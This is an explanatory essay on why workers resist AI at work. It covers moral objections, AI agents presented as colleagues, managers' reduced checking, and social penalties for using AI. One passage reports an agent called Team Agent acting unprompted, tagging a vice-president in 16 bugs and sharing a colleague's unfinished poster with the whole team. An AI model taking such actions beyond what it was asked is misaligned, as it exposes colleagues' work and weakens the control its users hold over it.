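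For the 40 uses of AI by organisations, the fitted equation was:

Acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability

In the equation, each quality's value is the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. The example below uses made-up shares to show what the equation would predict for Leila's condolence letters if the assistant improved, and if the company instead told families how it writes them.

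| | Letters now | Better AI | Families told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Beneficial | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Dishonest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unnatural | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reduces accountability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Predicted acceptability** | **3.11** | **3.86** | **4.02** |

With these numbers, a sentence at the bottom of the letter has a slightly larger effect than removing all the risk and nearly doubling the share of people who see a benefit. This example is weak evidence, because the equation describes differences between uses, and changing one use might not have the effect it implies. But it does fit the wider results. For organisations' uses of AI, perceived benefit was not a statistically significant predictor once the other qualities were in the equation, while dishonesty and unnaturalness were both strong predictors. For personal uses, benefit was the strongest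 predictor.

The 91.4% may be misleading, because people who dislike a use may tick "dishonest" and "unnatural" just to express their dislike. In that case, the qualities wouldn't explain the verdict. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by comparing people who found a use acceptable with people who found it unacceptable. The two groups largely agreed about which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduced accountability more (0.66). They agreed a bit less about dishonesty (0.59) and unnaturalness (0.55), and only weakly about benefit (0.20).

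The team then averaged the two groups' perceptions, so that neither group's verdict could bias them, and predicted acceptability again. The share of variation explained fell from 91.4% to 46.6%. Eriksson and colleagues regard this check as very conservative, and it probably is. Still, the drop is large enough that some of the original figure almost certainly came from people ticking whatever matched their overall opinion. The qualities predict well which uses will cause trouble, but it is less certain that they explain why.

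These results are compatible with the single factor that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found, because people can differ in their general attitude to AI and still agree that some uses are much less acceptable than others. Almost everyone finds an AI that launches missiles worse than one that answers the phone, but some people are more opposed than others to both. Exam results can show the same pattern, with some questions harder than others for everyone and some students doing better than others on nearly every question.

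### Principle or rationalised feeling

Researchers disagree about what it means when someone would still object to AI after every hypothetical improvement. Inzlicht sees it as a failure of thinking. The abstract of Heterodox Academy's talk *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026) argues that moralisation leads a person to ignore evidence, forgo benefits and "treat an empirical question as a settled verdict". Inzlicht describes a familiar conversation in which a colleague objects to AI's water use, switches to its errors when someone disputes the water figures, and finally says that the effort of doing the work oneself is what counts. On this reading, the feeling came first and the colleague is looking for arguments to fit it.

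There is some evidence that people decide what they think of a use of AI first and assess its usefulness afterwards. People who moralised AI typically justified their opposition in practical terms, even though most opponents said that practical improvements wouldn't change their minds. The near-total disagreement about benefits in Eriksson's survey also seems to fit this explanation.

But a person who changes arguments may just have several. If Leila also thought the drafts were stilted, she wouldn't be rationalising when she turned to her other objection after that one was refuted. People also tend to offer the reasons they expect a listener to accept. An employee who has learned that listeners take "it makes mistakes" more seriously than "it's wrong" will start with the mistakes, so the last argument they give may be their real objection.

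A more basic reply is that some principles are not supposed to give way to benefits. Most people would object to their employer reading their medical records without permission, and would go on objecting even if the employer showed that it could put the information to excellent use. They understand the evidence, but they are objecting to the lack of consent, which the benefits don't change. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives an AI example. Conscience makes people take their time over decisions with moral weight, so handing those decisions to a machine that feels nothing, however accurate it is, can seem like cheating.

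People who care a great deal about consequences can also hold firm rules. *What Deontological Bars?* discusses people who try to do as much good as possible but won't break certain rules to do it, such as a ban on assassinating elected leaders, even terrible ones. Somebody always thinks a given leader's policies are bad enough to justify assassination, so a rule with an exception for sufficiently bad leaders would protect nobody. An employee might similarly defend a flat rule against AI-written condolence letters by arguing that each exception would look harmless and the company would end up automating all the letters.

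None of this shows that a particular consequence-insensitive objection is a good one. Many people once thought interracial marriage was wrong whatever its effects, and their certainty did not make the belief any better. The surveys can't distinguish a sound principle from a prejudice, because people would give the same answers in either case. Oldemburgo de Mello seems to accept this. By Inzlicht's account, she grants in her follow-up essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), that refusing to weigh consequences could be a reasonable position on AI, and then asks whether it is. That seems the right question, and answering it requires looking at people's reasons for objecting.

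The hypothetical question may also fail to measure what it is meant to, because some respondents may not accept its premise. Someone who thinks AI will never be safe in a courtroom may, when asked to suppose that it is, just repeat their opinion of AI in courtrooms. A researcher would then record a doubt about performance as a moral objection.

Others may reject the idea that AI could be "better" at the job at all. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* points out that a funeral requires presence and that people may value a work of art because somebody made it. For someone who sees pastoral care this way, a superior AI priest is a contradiction. Their objection is partly about performance, but it won't fade as AI improves, because they think being human is part of doing the job well.

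People's stated views can mislead in either direction. It is easy to say in a survey that one would welcome a flawless AI accountant, but people may feel differently when it arrives and a neighbour is out of work. People who say they would never change their minds are predicting their own future opinions, and many will turn out to be wrong.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking how much better AI would have to be, instead of whether any improvement would be enough. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment that does this with about 1,500 US adults. It looks for the smallest improvement in performance, equal treatment or cost at which each person would accept leaving a decision to AI. The cases include autonomous weapons and AI judges, and the experiment uses an incentivised donation task to check what people say.

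Chan and Kurtis also vary whether the AI acts alone or under human oversight, which should help to distinguish between different principled objections. A person who objects that nobody is accountable for a machine's verdict might accept an AI judge with a human supervisor while rejecting a far more accurate one that works alone. A person who thinks that only humans may sentence other humans would probably reject both.

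## Whether AI is a tool or a colleague

Ordinary offices also face the question of who is responsible for a machine's decisions, because some employers now introduce AI agents as members of staff. An AI colleague is an AI system that people present or regard as a member of the team rather than a tool. In July 2024, the human-resources (HR) software company Lattice announced that it would give AI "digital workers" their own employee records. Many HR professionals objected, and the company dropped the plan within days.

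Other companies have nonetheless listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. In a survey of 1,261 HR and finance managers reported in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), 23% said their organisation did so. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, from the same team, wrote in a summary for the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, that leaders often assume treating AI as an employee will make it feel less foreign to workers. If that assumption is right, reluctance to see AI as a colleague is a barrier to uptake.

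### What makes someone a colleague

Colleagues share goals, help each other, answer for their work, and respond to praise and sanction. Today's agents do some of this.

- **Shared goals.** An agent can work towards a team's goal without instructions for each step. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, describe one that messaged an employee whose work had drifted from the team's plan. But the employee has something to gain or lose if the project fails, and the agent doesn't.
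- **Mutual help.** Agents help people, and people correct and coach agents. About 84% of the managers whom Wiles and colleagues told to check an AI tool's drafts were willing to coach it. That is closer to maintenance than to doing someone a favour, because the person who benefits is the coach.
- **Answering for one's work.** An agent can list what it did and offer reasons, but it can't bear the cost of a mistake. Matthew Kropp, one of Wiles's co-authors, told Fortune (2026) that nobody can hire or fire an AI, so a person has to be responsible.
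- **Praise and sanction.** A company can retrain an agent or switch it off, but neither gives the agent a reason to try harder. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied once asked an engineering lead to criticise it in private instead of in front of the team, and one employee concluded that it had feelings. Its developers had told it to be friendly and social, so the message is weak evidence that it minded.

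Agents therefore partly meet the conditions about goals and help but fail those about accountability and sanction. An employee who won't call an agent a colleague has a reasonable point about responsibility, whatever they believe about human uniqueness.

### When managers check an AI employee's work

About a week after their survey, Wiles and colleagues gave the managers 20 minutes to check five documents containing deliberate errors. HR managers checked job descriptions and finance managers checked budgets. The team told a random third of them that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another third read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that it was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The analysis covered 813 managers.

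Across these managers as a whole, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Effects appeared only among managers whose employers already listed AI agents on their organisation charts.

| | All managers: AI tool | All managers: AI employee | Agents on chart: AI tool | Agents on chart: AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
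| Share of errors caught | 41% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a further review | 46% | 48% | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility given to themselves (out of 100) | 59 | 58 | 51 | 42 |
| Responsibility given to the AI (out of 100) | 14 | 17 | 19 | 27 |

Each figure for the AI employee is the average for the AI tool plus the label's estimated effect. The accuracy score combines the share of errors that a manager caught with the share of their flags that marked real errors. It fell by 16% in the subgroup, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives the same figure for the version of the paper published in July 2026. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that people caught 18% fewer errors but does not mention that this was true only of a subgroup.

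Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers who use an AI tool feel like authors checking their own work, while managers of an AI employee feel that they are supervising somebody else's. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports one manager's account of an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. Wiles and colleagues think the label only has this effect where the organisation has made it believable, for instance by putting agents on the org chart. Documents from Alex, a human employee, were not checked as carelessly, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the drop in care.

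This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. If the survey's 23% also holds for the 813 managers, the subgroup had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The subgroup's shift in responsibility differed from other managers' only at the 10% significance level, not the usual 5%. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't include the comparison by organisation chart, and the full analysis plan isn't public.

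Wiles and colleagues found that daily AI use, company size and being in the technology industry did not explain the pattern. But they randomised only the labels, not which companies put agents on their charts, and companies that do so may differ in other ways that explain it.

The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers read that they had "recently started" using the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. It would be sensible to check a new tool more carefully than an assistant with a six-month record, regardless of the label.

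The extra requests for review aren't clearly a mistake. Almost every manager asked for another reviewer when asking carried no penalty, so the team added stakes. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Since most managers probably caught fewer than half, asking was usually the right choice. By this standard, the AI employee label raised the share of correct decisions in the subgroup by about 17 percentage points.

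Wiles told HCAMag that these managers were "kicking it down the road", which is a fair complaint if the next reviewer does the same. Still, when a manager has checked work badly, asking for help is better than signing off on it.

The AI employee label did not make managers more eager to adopt AI or spend time learning it. About 90% of managers who read about a tool already wanted to adopt AI, which left little room for improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether the label would persuade someone reluctant, like Piotr, who dislikes an assistant that greets him by name.

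In the survey, managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee were more eager to adopt it, but they were also more worried about their jobs and less trusting of how the organisation would use it. Managers whose leaders presented it as a tool were also eager, without the same increase in worry. Kropp and colleagues write in their summary that the experiment showed that humanising AI erodes professional identity and trust. In the March 2026 draft of the paper, however, the evidence for this is the survey's correlations, which can't show that the framing caused the worry.

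### Who people blame when an AI is on the team

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the opposite effect. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. In the scenario, an audit then found that the pair had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which of them was at fault.

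In one study, participants imagined being the employee and rated their share of responsibility from 0 (none of it mine) to 100 (all of it mine). They rated it 41 with a human partner and 48 with an AI. In another, participants judging the employee from outside gave them 51 points for falsifying clients' financial information with a human partner and 65 for doing so with an AI. The gap was nearly as large after a minor filing error.

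Nyilasy and colleagues think the effect occurs because people see an AI as acting within limits that others have set, which makes the human seem like the one who could have questioned or overridden the decision. Participants did rate the human as more autonomous when the partner was an AI, and these ratings statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. However, they gave the ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying a judgment they had already made. Two other explanations had less support, since working with an AI didn't noticeably threaten people's sense of their own worth, and beliefs about whether the AI had a mind didn't account for the effect.

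The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared two descriptions of the same AI. People may blame an AI employee more than they would a tool but less than they would a person. There is a hint of this in Wiles and colleagues' data. In organisations without agents on their charts, managers took about 4 points more responsibility for ALEX-3's documents than for the human Alex's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

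The situations also differ. The loan studies asked about an imagined partnership of equals after something had gone wrong, while Wiles's managers were supervisors doing a real checking task, and no one had yet come to harm. A person could easily check an AI employee's work too lightly and then feel responsible when a complaint arrives. That would be bad for an employer, because feeling guilty afterwards doesn't catch errors.

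### Seeing AI as a teammate and being told that it is one

Employees may see an AI as a colleague, or their employer may only describe it as one. *What's in a Name?* (2026), an article in *Human Factors*, tests the two separately and gets different results.

The first of its three studies surveyed 751 US employees who used AI at least once a week. Those who saw AI as a teammate were more accepting of it on measures such as perceived usefulness and trust. As with the students' AGAWA scores, the causation could be reversed, since people who find AI helpful may come to think of it as a teammate. The survey also excluded people who rarely or never use AI, the people an employer would want to persuade.

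The other two studies were experiments in which participants read about an AI labelled either a "teammate" or something less collaborative ("support" in one experiment, "tool" in the other). People attributed more of a mind to the "teammate", meaning more ability to plan and to feel, and those who attributed more of a mind to the AI were generally more accepting of it. But among people who attributed the same amount of mind to the AI, those who had read "teammate" were less accepting on some measures. The label therefore seems to both raise and lower acceptance, and the two effects could largely cancel out. The article suggests "support" as a safer word for today's systems.

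Describing an AI as a teammate or a tool may not change how people see it. *Emerging Scholars' Showcase* includes an experiment with 217 people in which the description made no difference. Participants who saw the AI as a teammate, however it was described, reported a stronger sense of team cohesion.

Giving an AI more of a colleague's responsibilities may affect its adoption more than calling it one. According to the review *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, people become less willing to adopt AI as it takes on more responsibility, and more worried about their jobs, even when they agree that it could be useful. Seeing the AI work well and being able to override it both reduce this reaction.

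### An agent that fits neither word

Most of this evidence comes from labels on documents and from imagined AI systems. Qadri and colleagues studied a working agent, which they call Team Agent, over five months in more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It had its own account, read the teams' chats and documents, and could schedule meetings, report software bugs and message people without being asked. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. Some of the researchers had built the agent, but the interviewers had not.

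The interviewees disagreed about what Team Agent was. One said their teammates were human and the agent wasn't. Another's team gave it a name, called it "she" and trusted it more because of its personality. Some found its praise and emojis fake, and one of them wanted an impersonal tool instead, which is close to Piotr's view.

Qadri and colleagues conclude that neither "tool" nor "teammate" describes such an agent well. A person decides when to use a tool and what for, and is responsible for the result. Team Agent often acted without being asked. For example, it tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs and shared a link to a colleague's unfinished poster with the whole team. Calling it a tool would hide that it made these decisions itself.

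Calling an AI agent a teammate assumes that it cares about its reputation, feels shame and has earned trust over time. A new employee who shared a colleague's unfinished poster would probably be embarrassed and more careful afterwards, but one interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent had even stored an instruction to respond less often.

Team Agent also made it less clear who was dealing with a problem. One interviewee described a "bystander effect" in which colleagues stayed silent after the agent replied to a request for help because they assumed someone was handling it. Wiles's subgroup similarly checked an AI employee's work less well, but with Team Agent the cause was what the agent did as well as what people called it.

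Qadri and colleagues propose treating agents as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor". This means giving an agent its own permissions, stating which people are responsible for its actions, and letting it act on its own initiative only as it proves reliable. The term is clumsy, but the suggestions are sensible. The study can't show how common the problems are, because it covers a small group of people at one technology company, 11 of them software engineers.

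### Whether the reluctance is a barrier or a safeguard

Reluctance to call AI a colleague seems to be at most a small barrier to adoption. In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, only about a third of the managers who read about an AI tool were comfortable with an AI agent on their organisation chart, while about 90% wanted to adopt AI tools. These managers were unusually enthusiastic, but their answers show that someone can be eager to use AI without wanting it as a colleague.

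Discomfort with AI as a colleague can be a bigger barrier when the product only works as a member of the team. Some of Qadri and colleagues' interviewees moved conversations to private chats to avoid Team Agent, and an agent can't coordinate work it can't access. But they were also reacting to its mistakes and to the feeling that it was watching them, and calling it something else would not have fixed either problem.

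The reluctance is a useful safeguard because it reminds people that they still have to check the work. It isn't enough, though, since managers who thought they were checking a tool's drafts caught only 41% of the errors in the time they had. Calling an agent that acts on its own a "tool" can also give people false comfort.

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every agent a human owner who is responsible for its work, and setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. At the insurance company, this would mean telling Joan which summaries she answers for and giving her enough time to read the files behind them. It's not yet clear that naming an owner would restore the care managers lost when they read about ALEX-3. The team could find out by repeating the experiment with one more group of managers, who are told they will answer for any error ALEX-3 makes.

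## Being judged for using AI

An employee who has no objection to AI may still avoid it because other people object. Suppose Leila mentions that she thinks AI-written condolence letters are deceitful. Colin doesn't agree, but he writes letters too, and he now has a reason to write them himself or to keep quiet about using AI. One person's moral objection can make people who don't share it less likely to use AI because of the social cost, which is the standing they expect to lose if they are seen using it.

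The disapproval can also come from a less considered view than Leila's moral objection. Colin's manager thinks that people who use AI are lazy. That is still a judgement of someone's character, and it can put Colin off using AI just as much.

### What people think of AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which found that workers expect others to think less of them for using AI, and that others do think less of them. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments one by one.

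In the first study, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to tell anyone how they had done the task.

In the second study, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than either other group. The employee's age, gender and occupation varied across 384 descriptions, and none of these changed the result.

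In the third experiment, about 1,700 people acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on how well the candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI themselves tended to choose the candidate who never used it, and managers who used it often tended to prefer the daily user.

In the last study, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual tasks, such as handwriting notes, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. People who didn't use AI saw AI users as lazier and a worse fit, especially for manual work. For digital work that clearly suited AI, the penalty disappeared, and AI users even seemed a slightly better fit.

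In an earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) explain these judgments by arguing that AI reduces the effort and ability needed to get a result. An observer who sees a good report can no longer tell how much effort or ability it took from the employee, and tends to assume it took little.

*A Costly Co-Pilot?* comes closer to measuring a moral judgement. Across four studies in three countries, 1,219 participants judged people who had done a task with or without AI. They rated the AI users lower in moral character, less attractive as partners to cooperate with, and less deserving of the outcome. The effects were large, and differences in perceived effort accounted for all of them.

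This suggests that people mind someone getting a result without working for it more than they mind the technology. But Reif and colleagues found that employees were judged more harshly for getting help from AI than from another source, so a dislike of shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. People may assume that AI does more of the work than a helpful colleague would.

Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that people judge the use of AI most harshly for personal and social tasks, and far less harshly for writing code or organising schedules. In the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Everett explains that people think someone who uses AI for a personal or social task cares less about it and puts less effort into it. Condolence letters are therefore among the tasks where Colin would be judged most harshly for using AI.

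Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, asked 1,026 engineers to review identical code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was bigger for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues found no such differences by age or gender. The results may differ because the engineers reviewed work in their own field, while the online participants in Reif and colleagues' study read a description of a stranger. It isn't clear which result would hold in a typical office.

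In most of this research, the evaluators didn't know the people they were judging. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for someone with an established reputation for hard work. In two studies with 399 people, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) found that labelling a message as written with AI did not necessarily lower opinions of the sender. But the message became weaker evidence of their character, so a thank-you note or an apology earned them less credit.

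### How much managers trust an AI user's time report

Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues tested whether managers would act on their distrust when money was at stake. The best-known figures from their six studies are 68% and 24%. Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, explains that these are predicted probabilities of a manager relying on the number of minutes that a worker reported spending on a task, so they are not the share of employees whom managers trusted.

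The workers in the first study wrote a social media post for a university research platform however they liked, then reported how long it took. Software that detects AI-generated and plagiarised text classified the posts. Each of 392 full-time managers learned how the software had classified a worker's post, without seeing the post, and chose whether to rely on the time report or pay to check it. Managers who checked ended up with a $1.00 bonus. Those who relied on the report received $1.50 if it was honest and nothing if the worker had exaggerated.

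The probability of relying was 68% when the worker wrote the post unaided, 24% when a language model generated it, and 11% when the worker plagiarised it. The managers never saw the post, so its quality can't explain the difference.

The payoffs probably make the gap look bigger than the difference in trust. A manager who cares only about the money should rely on the report if 1.50 × *p* is greater than 1.00, where *p* is the probability that the report is honest, so whenever *p* is above two thirds. A manager who thinks that 70% of unaided writers and 60% of AI users report honestly would rely on every unaided writer and check every AI user. A ten-point difference in trust would then produce a 100-point difference in how often the manager relies on each group.

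The managers also had reason to be suspicious, because a person who generates a post in two minutes could greatly exaggerate how long it took. They learned about the AI from detection software, which may have made the worker look like someone who had been caught. But managers also rated AI users lower on standard survey measures of trust, even after the team accounted for how competent and professional they thought the users were. The drop in trust is real, but "managers trust AI users about a third as much" is not a fair summary of it.

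The last of the six studies was a field study that did not use the game. Academic supervisors judged real work by graduate students, and the penalty appeared there too, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan.

People will also pay to punish AI users, even when they gain nothing by it. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, paid people to count emojis in a grid, with or without an AI system that supplied the right answer. A representative sample of 491 people in the UK could then spend their own money to reduce the counters' bonuses, at 1p for every 5p destroyed. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of counters who had relied on the AI for every grid, and they destroyed more when a counter had used it for more grids.

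Participants punished AI users even though the rules allowed AI and every counter had a perfect score. However, imposing a 36p loss cost the punisher only about 7p, and people in such games destroy some of others' money even when nobody has provoked them. Counting emojis also has no purpose except the effort, so using AI for it may seem more like cheating than using it to draft a letter.

### What workers do when an evaluator can see

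Being judged for using AI affects uptake only if workers care about it. To test whether they do, Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US freelancers on the job platform Upwork in July 2025. Each sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After choosing a category, the worker saw an AI's recommendation and could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers, correctly, that the AI was right 85% of the time.

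The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat it for $20, based on scores from a human-resources specialist. For a random third of the workers, the specialist would see only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Every worker knew what the specialist would see.

| | AI use private | AI use visible |
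|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer (all images) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (when it disagreed) | 64% | 56% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who matched or beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose AI use was visible relied on the AI 4.3 percentage points less, a drop of about 14%, and their final accuracy was 2.7 points lower. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were not significantly more accurate, and the workers did not become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog simulated overriding 14% of the other group's switches at random, the accuracy gain from AI fell by almost exactly as much.

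Almog's model of the decision shows why a worker might knowingly accept this loss. Without an audience, a worker should switch whenever they are less confident in their own answer than in the AI's, so the threshold here is 85%. If they expect the evaluator to penalise each switch, they should subtract the penalty from that threshold. Later in the study, returning workers acted as evaluators, and they penalised a percentage point of AI reliance about 0.36 times as much as they rewarded a point of accuracy. A worker who expected that penalty would switch only if less than about 49% sure (0.85 − 0.36). Someone who was 60% sure of "bear" would stick with it, even though the AI's answer was more likely to be right.

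Almog calls the design conservative because it removed several ordinary reasons for hiding AI use. The workers knew that the specialist had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so they had no reason to show that they could manage without it. Fixing the number of repeat jobs in advance also made workers less likely to avoid the AI for fear of helping it replace them. Real managers judge people on vaguer criteria and for a wider range of future work, which gives employees more to worry about.

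I think the effect might also be smaller in an ordinary office because the specialist saw only two numbers about each person, one of which was AI use. Few managers judge their staff on so little information, though an employer that ranks people by their AI usage comes close.

Half of the workers whose AI use was visible also learned that the specialist knew about their strong track records. Despite this reassurance, they relied on the AI just as little as the other half. Some explained that it raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

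In the experiment, workers whose AI use was visible scored 8.6 points below the AI's own accuracy, and workers whose use was private scored 5.9 points below it. Fear of being judged therefore explains roughly a third of the visible group's shortfall. Algorithm aversion or overconfidence could explain much of the rest.

It is less clear that the workers feared a moral judgement. Almog let them choose a strength for the employer to mention in public feedback. When they thought the feedback would also reveal whether they used more AI than average, the share choosing "confidence in your own judgment" rose from 11.9% to 25.8%, while the shares choosing effort and skill fell. They mostly seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves, rather than lazy or dishonest. The AI was also an image classifier, not a generative system. There is good evidence that people disapprove of AI users and that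 an audience lowers use, but no experiment has yet traced a drop in one person's use to another person's moral disapproval.

### Guilt and disclosure

Workers were hiding their AI use well before these experiments. In a 2024 survey of more than 17,000 desk workers by the messaging company Slack, 48% preferred not to tell their managers they used AI, according to Ynet's *Half of employees hide their use of AI from managers*. In TechTarget's *AI workplace adoption comes bundled with fear, guilt*, Christina Janzer, who led research at Slack, said that people feared seeming lazy and that the strength of their guilt surprised her.

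Guilt and fear call for different responses. Colin feels no guilt, so he only needs his manager to stop joking about AI. A colleague who feels that using AI is cheating has partly accepted the manager's view, and might keep avoiding the assistant after the manager left. *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (2025) traces this reluctance to the idea that individual effort makes work authentic and shows a person's intellectual worth.

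Hiding AI use is often rational for the individual. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) cites research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even though the quality of the work was the same. Newcomers may have the most to lose. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a paper on freelancers, cites evidence that novices are penalized more than established professionals when people think their work is AI-generated.

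People who say they didn't use AI can be penalized too. Niszczota and Grützner's participants destroyed more of a counter's bonus when the counter *reported* using no AI than when they *knew* the counter had used none, presumably because they doubted the report. At high levels of use the pattern reversed, and counters who admitted relying heavily on the AI lost less than those whose heavy use was visible. Leila could face the same suspicion if her colleagues don't believe that she writes all her own letters.

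Secrecy is a problem for employers because somebody has to know which documents to check for an AI's mistakes. Almog's results suggest keeping these checks separate from performance reviews. Joan's manager could know that an AI drafted a claim summary, and check it accordingly, without anyone counting how many summaries Joan had drafted that way. Trust probably matters too, since Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers, whose study features in USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*, found that mistrust of the organisation discourages workers from being open about AI.

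### Where employers expect AI use

Many employers, however, now push their workers to use AI. In an early Slack survey reported by TechTarget, 83% of US workers whose employers encouraged generative AI used it, compared with 7% of those who received no encouragement. Like Kemp's figures on managers' support, these probably overstate the effect of encouragement, but selection alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

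Encouraging AI use seems to reduce the penalty as well. Meyers and colleagues found that managers trusted AI users less regardless of the task's importance or whether the managers used AI themselves. According to Blizovsky, permitting AI didn't help either, and only an explicit policy of encouraging it weakened the penalty until it was no longer statistically significant. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the penalty persists where employers encourage AI. The two fuller accounts contradict this, though a penalty that is no longer statistically significant may still exist.

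Employers also send mixed signals. Tangermann describes the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-written internal messages after receiving so many of them, and another chief executive who threatened to fire the next person to send unedited ChatGPT text. An employee who is told to use AI and then sees a colleague mocked for it may sensibly use it as little as possible.

In a workplace that expects employees to use AI, people who don't use it can be judged for that. In Reif and colleagues' experiment, managers who often used AI tended to pass over candidates who never did. Leila would risk her reputation in such a workplace by refusing to use the assistant, and some people in her position will pretend to use it.

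In Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, Reif and colleagues advise managers to use AI openly themselves. That is reasonable, but it matters which tasks they use it for. In a study covered by Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI*, 83% of respondents considered managers sincere when they used a little AI in their emails, but only 40% did when managers used a lot. Staff minded AI less in factual emails, and they judged their own AI use more leniently than their manager's. Colin's manager would do better to show the team an AI-drafted summary of a policy change than to send AI-written praise.

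### Whether the penalty will fade

The penalty may shrink as AI use spreads, because people can infer little about someone from their use of AI once nearly everyone uses it. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* raises the possibility that perceptions will shift as AI becomes normal. Reif and colleagues found that frequent users were less likely to see other users as lazy, which would imply a smaller penalty as more people become frequent users. But people who approve of AI are also more likely to take it up, so a sceptic who starts using AI won't necessarily become more lenient.

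However, the managers in Meyers's studies who used AI themselves still distrusted AI users, and Almog's freelancers penalised other people for relying on an AI that they had just used themselves. Younger people don't seem to be more accepting either. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated fictitious doctors as less warm and less competent if their advertisements mentioned using AI, and the effect was stronger among younger participants.

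Experience with AI may change some suspicions and not others, which would reconcile these results. Managers who use AI know that it takes some skill, so they may stop seeing other users as incompetent. They also know how quickly it writes a post, which gives them good reason to doubt a claim that one took 40 minutes. If this is right, the penalty for seeming incapable should fade fastest, while the penalty for claiming too much credit or too many hours could last as long as employers pay for time.

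Personal messages are the other likely exception. People value an apology or a condolence letter partly because somebody took the trouble to write it, and wider use of AI doesn't change that. Colin will probably soon be able to draft routine claims letters with the assistant openly, but some colleagues will probably still think less of him if he uses it for the letters to bereaved families.

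## How much resistance lowers the use of AI

An objection to AI lowers its use only if the objection outweighs what the person would gain. Colin might put up with his manager's jokes if the assistant saved him an hour a day, but not if it saved him five minutes. A simple rule illustrates how gains and objections combine, though it has not been tested and all its numbers are invented.

### When a worker uses AI

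A worker uses AI on a task when:

*share kept × gain > effort + moral cost + social cost*

The gain is the time the AI saves. Workers keep only a share of it because employers often fill the freed time with more work. Effort covers learning the tool and checking its output. It can also include unease like Piotr's, which makes a task feel longer. Moral cost is what the worker would give up to avoid doing something they think is wrong.

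The rule measures everything in minutes, so a social cost of 15 means Colin would spend 15 extra minutes on a task to avoid the jokes.

Suppose the assistant saves each of the insurance company's four employees 40 minutes on a task, and each keeps half, or 20 minutes. A better assistant would save each of them 60 minutes, of which they would keep 30, and its work would take half as long to check.

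| | Effort | Moral cost | Social cost | Total cost now | Total cost with better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| Piotr | 22 (10 checking, 12 unease) | 0 | 0 | 22 | 17 |
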